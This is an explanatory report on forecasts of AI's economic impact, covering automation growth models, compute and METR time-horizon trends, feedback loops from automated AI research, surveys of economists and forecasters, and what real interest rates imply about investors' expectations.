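Some economists have tried to derive the pace of automation instead of fitting it to past data. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation*, machines learn new tasks from accumulated data. If automation eventually becomes complete, it is always slow in the long run, with the share of tasks left to people shrinking as a power of time. Under the simplest such rule, if people still did half of today's tasks after ten years, they would do a quarter after thirty and an eighth after seventy, so each halving would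 take twice as long as the one before. The model still produces explosive growth once capital also accumulates, while wages stagnate in the long run. Slow automation of the last tasks is therefore not enough to rule out explosive growth.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model called GATE, in which growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating 50–70% of them. These results surprised Epoch's researchers, but the weak-link formula can produce similar growth if automation happens fast enough. With a σ of 0.5, making 30% of tasks free doubles output, provided that all displaced workers become equally productive elsewhere. If this happened over four years, the economy would grow by about 20% a year, whereas the same change spread over forty years would add less than two percentage points a year.

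## Forecasting from trends in AI capability and AI research

The growth models' results depend heavily on how quickly machines take over tasks, and past automation may be a poor guide to that pace. Many AI researchers instead choose a measure of AI's ability, or of the computing power behind it, and extend its past growth to estimate when it will reach a level they think would transform the economy. The measure, the projected growth and the chosen level can each be wrong.

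### Computing power and the brain

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra measured progress by the computation that developers use to train a single AI system, and used the human brain as her standard. Her smallest comparison was the computation a brain performs in its first 30 years, which is about 10^24 operations if it performs about 10^15 a second. The largest was the computation that all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. She gave most weight to estimates in between, for training an artificial network about as powerful as a brain. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to around 2040.

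Developers passed 10^24 operations in 2022 without transforming the economy, so the smallest comparison, to which she had given little weight, was too low. She also underestimated progress in software, assuming that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that it falls by two-thirds every year, which means halving in under eight months. Training computation has also grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At these rates, effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, grows about 13-fold a year.

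At that pace, progress through the whole range from 10^24 to 10^41 would take only 15 years. If algorithms improved as slowly as Cotra assumed, it would take about 22. Uncertainty about the brain therefore matters less than it seemed to in 2020, if the growth continues.

Davidson's 2023 report on "takeoff speeds" estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. His model accounted for AI speeding up research on chips and software along the way. His central estimate was about three years, ending in the early 2040s. AI has since taken over a good deal of work in AI research, as he assumed it would. But there is no agreed way to tell when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, so it is hard to say whether the three years have begun.

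### Time horizons and capability scores

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, and a system's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR has over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays professionals to attempt most of them. It runs each AI system six times on every task, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and takes the time at which the curve crosses 50% as the 50% horizon.

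The horizon has grown exponentially, but the rate depends on the period measured. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports METR's doubling times as 196 days for 2019–2025 and 131 days since 2023. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about three months since 2024. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

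From a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, five doublings would lead to 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work:

| Period of the trend | Doubling time | Date of a three-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | January 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | February 2028 |
| Since 2024 | about 3 months | summer 2027 |

Chan and colleagues extend the fastest trend to tasks of several months by mid-2028, and call such extrapolations tentative.

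When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The present test therefore cannot be used to check any of the dates in the table.

The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that AI progress will slow from 2026 or 2027. Developers have been moving more of their computing budget into reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and learns from its successes. Once that share is large, they can't keep raising it.

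However, some recent forecasts from trends have underestimated the pace of progress. One, based on data up to April 2026, was that AI models' time horizons on tasks they must do without writing out their reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably already has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model can do nearly all the tasks in the test.

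The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score, so it depends less on any single set of tasks. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. The index is useful for comparing models, but nobody knows what score a model would need to transform the economy.

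### How AI research could speed itself up

If AI does a growing share of AI research, past trends could underestimate future progress. With a small addition, the earlier equation for ideas shows when this would happen:

ΔA = c × R^λ × A^φ

Here A is the quality of AI software, R is research effort, and λ describes how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A rises over time if

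r = λ / (1 − φ)

is greater than one. With an r of 1.2, doubling research effort eventually makes software 2.3 times as good, which supports 2.3 times the effort in the next round. With an r of 0.8, it makes software only 1.7 times as good, and progress slows down.

Bloom estimated this return at only 0.32 for the American economy. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Using the average, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months and nothing else slowed the process, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

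Their average estimate of λ is 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. This is hard to believe, because researchers often duplicate each other's work, and Tadepalli's model does not allow λ to exceed one. But setting λ to one while keeping r the same only lengthens the year and a half to about two years. The value of r matters much more, and for two of the three areas its 90% range includes values below one.

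The loop can also run through several kinds of research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research sectors in which progress in one speeds up progress in others. Suppose that 1% better software raises the yearly improvement in software by 0.7% and in chips by 0.4%, and that 1% better chips raise the yearly improvement in chips by 0.7% and in software by 0.4%. Neither could keep accelerating alone, because 0.7 is less than one. But if both get 1% better, the yearly improvement in each rises by 1.1%, so growth speeds up.

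They add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors makes their equations reach infinity within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent this if automation elsewhere advances fast enough. This result describes the model's feedback and assumes that AI can do all software research.

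Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the probability that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops with higher probabilities are also slower, because factories take years to build.

Even the software loop takes time to complete. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that progress cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the time per loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If it always took at least three months, ten successive generations would take at least two and a half years, however much better each one was. Developers can shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but it is unclear by how much.

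There could also be more AI researchers than useful work for them to do at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of about 20 million top researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's systems. Standard models assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this assumption implausible, because research can be split into only so many useful tasks at once. Its author still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

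### How strong the loop is now

AI companies publish self-reported figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic says AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Chan and colleagues also cite the company's estimate that AI did 26% of its research and development work in August with only general oversight from people, up from 1% in March. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

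These shares don't directly measure how much faster work gets done. Anthropic weights its tasks by staff time, so if AI took over 26% of the work and changed nothing else, staff could do about 35% more in the same hours. AI also helps with the rest of the work, and Anthropic's researchers estimate their own gain at roughly fourfold. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own at 1.4- to 2-fold.

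Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues used the Anthropic figure to test whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of software progress > 1

They set the return to research at one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year. They set the last number at 6.5, from the relation between computation and ECI scores. For AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15% (one divided by 6.5). A fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 is only about 9% a point. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. They conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

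The true gain per point may be even lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and research needs more than staff time. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the last doubling, from twofold to fourfold, came from only the last five points, the gain was about 15% for each of those points.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. Assuming tenfold instead of threefold progress, with the same growth in research effort, would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, which a gain of 9% would exceed. Their calculation gives some reason to think the loop is still too weak, but it can't settle the question, and they say self-sustaining acceleration could come in the near future.

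Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that this calculation combines. AI has to become capable of more research tasks, or the tasks left to people will slow the research. It also has to do each task with less computation, or a fixed stock of chips cannot run more AI researchers. He measures the first kind with METR's time horizons, and estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do.

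For progress to sustain its own acceleration, the returns to capability and efficiency must both be above one. He estimates 3.45 for capability, but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions were met in 49% of his simulations, which varied the inputs across published estimates. He stresses that this figure is a share of simulations, not the probability that it will happen. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty. His model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing power for training or experiments stops the process.

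### Chips, power and data

The world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Training computation has grown faster. If it kept growing 4.5-fold a year, and training runs took no longer than now, the largest run's share of the world's AI chips would have to double about every two years.

If computing power stopped growing, better algorithms would still lengthen time horizons, but more slowly. Tadepalli uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth. If they kept improving at the same pace, a doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 285. Time horizons would then take nearly four years to grow from 16 hours to three months of work, instead of less than two.

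Algorithms would probably not keep improving at the same pace, though, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. Some improvements also help only in very large models. Chan and colleagues think the limited evidence rules out runaway progress from software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to training runs. But nobody knows whether they have to, since researchers can already predict some large-scale results from small experiments.

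Electricity and money could run short too. Spending that began at 1% of GDP and tripled every year would exceed GDP in just over four years. Local opposition is already a problem, and led American developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

A shortage of data may slow progress in some subjects more than in others. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Developers now rely more on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. This could keep progress fast in those subjects but slow it in others, such as biology, where feedback from the real world is slow or expensive.

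### From test scores to the economy

METR also needs tasks that a computer can score, so it uses self-contained ones with clear instructions. Most jobs involve other people and can't be scored this way. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that its performance drops substantially when its work is judged as a whole instead of by an automatic test. The human times also come from people new to the task, as a freelancer might be. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do what an employee who knows the project and the customers does in a day.

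A model with a 50% success rate overall may still succeed every time at some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell in advance which tasks it always got right could safely hand those over to it.

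If the risk of failure were the same for every minute of human working time, a system with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of only about 14 minutes at 99%. GPT-5's results suggest that failures are less random than this, so the true figure may be very different. METR doesn't measure the 99% horizon because doing so would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Reliability matters more when mistakes do more harm. A programmer can discard code that fails its tests and ask for another version, but an electrician's mistake can start a house fire.

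Computers can check many results in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that acceleration in a narrow set of abilities is more likely in the near term than acceleration across the economy. AI might rapidly get better at improving software while remaining poor at judging which scientific questions matter. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) finds that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining bottlenecks limit progress.

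Robots get slower and more expensive feedback than software does. A system learning to program can make thousands of attempts in a day, and a computer can check them all. A robot learning to rewire a house can work only as fast as its arms move, may damage the house, and needs somebody to inspect the result. Simulations can replace some of this practice, but only where they match real walls and cables closely enough. Chan and colleagues allow for AI that is superhuman at scientific research but not yet at handling objects, though such AI might also speed up work on robots.

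METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, but with horizons of very different lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold gap is about ten doublings, or less than four years if the horizon doubles every 131 days. If physical work followed the same trend, even a gap of that size would make little difference to a forecast for 2100. METR's main test includes no physical tasks, so it cannot show whether physical work will follow the trend.

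## What economists and forecasters expect

Someone who accepts every trend in AI ability still has to judge how such AI would affect output, jobs and wealth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked people to forecast AI's progress and its economic effects separately. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. About half of the AI experts worked for AI companies and the rest for think tanks. Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions about world politics.

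The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- With slow progress, AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- With moderate progress, it handles almost all programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere that human drivers can.
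- With rapid progress, it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks and can shorten years of research to months or even days.

An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person. Respondents gave each description a probability. They then forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, both based on their overall views and assuming each description in turn was true.

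The description of slow progress was nearly out of date for programming within months. By May 2026, METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task in human working time that AI can complete half the time, had reached 16 hours, or two working days. METR's tasks are tidier than the work paying customers ask for, though.

### Modest growth, even with very capable AI

On average, economists gave a 39% chance to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. Yet their median forecast for growth was 2.5% a year at both dates, hardly above the recent rate of 2.4%. The other groups were not far away unless they assumed rapid progress:

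| Median forecast for 2050 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth a year, overall view | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth a year, rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Adults in the labour force, rapid progress | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth, rapid progress | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

The growth figures are averages for the five years before 2050.

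The economists' 2.5% is higher than most forecasts by governments, banks and similar bodies. Eight of nine such forecasts put growth for 2025–29 between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the two that extend to the late 2040s give 1.3% and 1.6%. The economists therefore seem to expect AI to raise growth somewhat, but not to bring anything like a new industrial revolution.

The economists' 2.5% forecast accounts for the possibility of rapid AI progress. Their median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probability of each scenario gives 2.5%. The forecast is modest because economists think that even AI better than people at most tasks would add only about a percentage point to growth.

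Because a median doesn't show how likely extreme outcomes are, Karger and colleagues also asked for high and low forecasts. Assuming rapid progress, the typical economist gave only a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would exceed 7%. Davidson gave a 60% chance of explosive growth if AI could do everything a remote worker does, but his forecast ran to 2100.

Economists most often explained their forecasts by pointing to how long earlier technologies took to spread. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and the years it takes to build power plants. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, reports in its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, that several noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth, though none has had machines that could replace most workers. The people who forecast the highest growth usually expected AI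 to make major scientific discoveries.

### Who the economists think would gain

If progress is rapid, the economists' forecasts imply that the American economy will be 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecasts. They put median household income at $100,000 instead of about $93,000, a gain of 7%. These figures are medians of separate answers and may not fit together exactly, but the gap suggests that the economists expect most of the extra output to go to people other than the typical household. The richest tenth held 71% of wealth in 2023. The forecast for 2050 is 80%, which would be the highest share since 1939.

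Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62% in early 2026. Economists expect it to be 59.2% in 2050 if progress is slow and 55% if it is rapid. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI and the rest of the fall mainly to ageing. The difference amounts to about 11 million of 270 million adults, which they round to 10 million. The economists expect unemployment to rise only to 6%, presumably because most people who lose their jobs would stop looking for work.

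The public and the economists made fairly similar forecasts but wanted different policies. The economists preferred to pay for retraining, and 14% of them supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public.

### Whether the disagreement is about AI or economics

Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) collected such forecasts and concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about how fast firms will adopt it or how easily it can replace people.

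Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They combined the economists' answers into one distribution and divided its variance, a measure of spread, into four parts. For growth in 2030, the shares were:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given level of AI progress | 16.1% |
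| Each economist's uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about AI progress | 0.3% |

Economists disagree more than fifty times as much about the effects of AI as about its progress, but both disagreements are small compared with each economist's own uncertainty.

The 0.3% is low partly because these economists expect rapid progress to change growth so little. A quarter of them put the chance of rapid progress at 20% or more, and another quarter put it below 7%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, the difference between 7% and 20% changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. If they all expected such AI to bring 30% growth, the same difference would change expected growth by more than 3.5 points, and they would disagree mainly about how soon it would arrive.

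Cunningham could therefore be right about published forecasts while Karger and colleagues are right about their respondents. Acemoglu assumed that AI would take over about 5% of tasks within a decade, while the models of explosive growth assume nearly all of them, so these forecasts are about different technologies. But the survey respondents still disagreed when they were asked to assume the same technology.

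The calculation treats slow and moderate progress as a single case, so it puts some disagreement about AI in the wrong row. Correcting this would probably not reverse the result for 2030. Raising the chance of slow progress from 17% to 60% would lower an economist's expected growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

The finding is much weaker for 2050, because the three descriptions stop at 2030. Two economists who both assume rapid progress until then can still imagine very different AI twenty years later, and the calculation would count that difference as a disagreement about economics. Bayesian Investor, who took part in the survey as a superforecaster, gives an example in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). He expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s whether progress before 2030 was moderate or rapid. He also doubts that adoption is a separate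 question from ability, because AI that could run a company could start new firms and take customers from existing ones without waiting for them to reorganise.

In a similar survey in February 2026, he forecast that the American economy would grow 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make it about 260 times larger. The typical superforecaster expected growth of 2.5% a year.

Extreme forecasts like his had limited influence on the pooled distributions because Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10%, so a forecast of 32% counts as 10%. The cap stops a few people from dominating the measured spread and leaves the medians unchanged, but it hides how much some respondents disagree. A quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of 10% or more for the late 2040s, assuming rapid progress.

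### Who answered

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 finished the survey, a response rate of 3%. They then removed 26 who didn't meet their criteria. They had hoped for 50 well-known economists and invited every living Nobel laureate in the subject, but only two people from the well-known group took part. The economists who completed the survey were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference, but weighting can't correct for views missing from the survey.

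The biggest concern is the low response from AI companies, where Bayesian Investor counts about 2,200 invitations to staff and only 30 completed surveys. He suspects that the people who expected the least from AI were the most willing to spend a day on a questionnaire. That is plausible, since $100 an hour is not much to a researcher at a leading AI company, but he has no direct evidence. People who think about AI's economic effects all the time might equally have been the most eager to answer.

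In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also put a shortened version of the questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has a different and larger set of AI experts. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, perhaps because of the later date. But the growth forecasts were similar to the main survey's. Assuming rapid progress, economists expected growth of 4.0% in 2050 and AI experts expected 6.0%. This makes it less likely that an unrepresentative sample explains the modest forecasts, unless the same sort of person volunteers for both surveys.

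Karger and colleagues accept that the forecasts might have been too cautious because the questionnaire showed respondents charts of historical data beside each question. Bayesian Investor quotes one economist who entered 20% growth as the best case for 2050, "material utopia for all", and added that such numbers become somewhat meaningless.

### When AI will match people

Surveys also ask when AI will be able to do whatever people can, and the answers depend heavily on how that ability is defined. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The group also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation completely, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two dates ought to be close, because an occupation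 consists of tasks.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has a question about when the first general AI system will arrive. To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour conversation test with expert judges, score highly on exams and programming problems, and assemble a model car from the instructions. Forecasters there have expected this in the early 2030s. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do some jobs, such as teaching kindergarten.

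The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) used definitions that come closer to economic change. Superforecasters and experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060. In a follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to fully replace human labour, or AI would have changed the world to a similar extent.

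| Source | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | One system passes four tests | Early 2030s |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2026 | AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks | Economists 20%, computer scientists 15%, by 2030 |
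| XPT follow-up, superforecasters | Cheap AI fully replaces labour, or changes the world as much | 13% by 2070 |

These forecasters disagree less than their dates suggest, because someone could expect AI to pass the Metaculus tests in the early 2030s and still doubt that it will replace all labour by 2070. But definitions can't explain the 69 years between the two AI Impacts dates, since both come from the same survey. The wording of the question seems to have changed what the researchers pictured, so either date alone gives an incomplete account of their answers.

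### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. AI researchers also moved their forecast for when machines will be able to do every task from 2060 to 2047 between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys.

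The tournament's forecasts about the causes of progress look no better. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* converts them into yearly rates. Superforecasters expected spending on training to grow by 6–11% a year, and experts by 6–20%. If hardware prices halve every two and a half years, 11% annual growth in spending buys less than 50% more computation each year. The computation in the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, and the gap is far too large for longer runs to explain. Superforecasters also expected better algorithms to raise efficiency by about 23–58% a year, while Cunningham and his colleagues at METR use an estimate of threefold a year.

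Some prominent AI researchers have overestimated how soon machines would replace human workers. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still wanted more radiologists.

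The Olympiad and radiologist forecasts were wrong in different ways. Forecasters have recently underestimated what AI can do, but nobody has yet shown that they underestimated its effect on the economy. American growth over the past five years has been close to normal, as most economists expected. This record is a reason to raise the 14% probability of rapid progress, but not necessarily the 3.5% growth forecast if it happens. Doubling that probability to 28%, and lowering the probability of slow progress by the same amount, would raise the economists' weighted growth forecast for 2030 by less than 0.2 percentage points.

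Superforecasters have the strongest evidence of skill of any group in these surveys, but it comes from questions that were answered within a year or so. No one has a comparable record on economic change several decades ahead. Forecasting Research Institute staff plan to compare the groups' forecasts for 2030 with what happens, which should at least show whether economists or AI experts were more accurate in the short run.

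### The years after 2050

Most surveys stop at 2050 or ask only for the date when some kind of AI will arrive. The 2022 tournament is a rare exception. It asked for the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100:

| Group | During the tournament | Follow-up survey |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78 people) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10 people) | 10% (58 people) |
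| Experts on the subject | 25% (5 people) | 5% (23 people) |

The superforecasters were consistent, and their estimate is about a tenth of Davidson's, even though his threshold was twice as high. The experts gave too few answers to support a firm conclusion. The figure for specialists was 25% when five people answered and 5% when 23 did.

Even the superforecasters' answers are slightly inconsistent. In the follow-up survey they gave a 3.8% chance of 15% growth by 2070, which is higher than their 3% for 2100, although the chance by 2100 should be at least as high as the chance by 2070. Small differences in the question or in who answered it could explain this. Such inconsistencies are a reason not to read much into whether the chance is 3% or 5%.

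These forecasts also date from before or soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the same forecasters' expectations for AI spending and AI's progress in mathematics have already proved too low. Karger and colleagues' respondents knew much more about modern AI, but nobody asked them about growth after 2050. Fifty more years of growth at the economists' 2.5% a year would multiply American output by about 3.4, while growth at the 5.3% that AI experts expect if AI progresses rapidly would multiply it by about 13.

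## What markets, company accounts and productivity statistics show

Unlike the surveys, bond prices reflect what investors do with their money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term interest rates would already be extremely high if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon.

### Why rapid growth should raise interest rates

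People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now and may prefer to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill everybody have no reason to save either. If either belief is common, fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher interest. This should raise the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Yields on inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, measure it fairly directly.

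The simplest version of the argument is the formula

r = ρ + g/σ

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth of consumption per person, and ρ is people's impatience, including the yearly risk that they will die. The last term, σ, describes how willing people are to move their consumption from one year to another. For a rough calculation, Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at one. If expected growth then rises from 2% to 10% a year, the real interest rate rises from 3% to 11%.

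Economists' values for σ range from about 0.2 to 2, which makes a large difference to the result:

| Expected growth a year | Real rate, σ = 0.5 | Real rate, σ = 1 | Real rate, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 10% | 21% | 11% | 6% |
| 30% | 61% | 31% | 16% |

Even with σ at two, raising growth from 2% to 10% would add four percentage points to the interest rate. A higher risk of extinction adds directly to ρ, so both hopes and fears about AI push the interest rate up. Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless. Faster growth would increase future profits, which raises share prices, but it would also increase the interest rate at which investors discount those profits, which lowers share prices.

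The formula assumes that people know how fast the economy will grow. If they are unsure, the prospect of faster growth raises the interest rate much less. A bond's fixed payment is worth most to people in the futures where they turn out poor, so its price depends mostly on those futures. Suppose growth of 2% a year gives a 30-year real rate of 3%, and investors then learn that growth might reach 30% a year in the last ten of those years. If they were certain it would, the rate would be about 12%. If they thought the chance was 50%, the rate would be about 5%, and at 10% it would be only 3.3%. A 10% chance of extinction within thirty years would also add about a third of a percentage point.

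Low interest rates are therefore strong evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth within thirty years. They are much weaker evidence about whether investors give it a 10% chance, and no evidence about growth from the late 2050s to 2100.

Chow and colleagues also tested whether growth and real interest rates have moved together. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds came before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Professional forecasts from 89 countries gave a similar result. But most of these countries have only two or three decades of data, so many of the 20-year periods overlap, and none includes growth close to 10% in a rich economy.

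Earlier studies with longer records found a weaker link between real interest rates and growth, or none. In September 2026, Menzie Chinn cited one of them in the Econbrowser post *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* to dispute a claim by Stephen Miran, a former White House economist, that high real rates were a sign of rapid growth to come. Chow and colleagues argue that most of the earlier studies had to estimate expected inflation from past inflation, and that such estimates can be badly wrong when inflation is changing quickly.

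### Real interest rates in late 2026

On 31 March 2026 the American 30-year real interest rate was 2.75%, the highest in more than twenty years. Halperin, interviewed in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), said this was still within historical norms and nothing like the rate you would see if investors shared San Francisco's expectations for AI. He thinks the real-rate test can rule out growth above 10% in the near future, but that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect.

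Rates have risen since then. *US-Anleihen* (2026), from the German investment site aktiencheck, reports a 30-year real rate of 3.19% on 23 November and a 10-year rate of 2.78%, about a percentage point higher than a year before. Four days earlier, the Treasury sold 10-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). The 10-year rate reached its record of 4.41% in January 2000, near the peak of the dot-com boom, and explosive growth did not follow.

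With ρ at 1% and σ at one, a real rate of 3.19% implies expected growth of about 2.2% a year. In the earlier example, the rate would rise by 0.44 points, as it has since March, if investors went from ruling out a decade of explosive growth to giving it one chance in eight. But attributing the whole rise to that change assumes that nothing else moved rates. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) shows the 10-year real yield rising by 0.29 points in the ten days to 16 November, so ordinary market movements could easily hide a modest change in beliefs about AI.

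Rates were also rising because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation and investors expected it to raise its own rate again in December. Asianet Newsable's *Yardeni Says AI Buildout Is Adding To Inflation Pressure* reports that Yardeni Research, an investment adviser, also blames a shortage of savings on large government deficits, retiring baby boomers and tighter immigration. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026).

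AI can also raise interest rates by increasing borrowing, even if lenders are no more hopeful about growth. Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that AI companies and governments were both selling more bonds as real borrowing costs in the major economies reached their highest in over a decade. Halperin mentions a single bond issue by Meta worth about $27 billion. Meta must expect its data centres to be profitable, but the bonds' buyers need only expect Meta to repay them.

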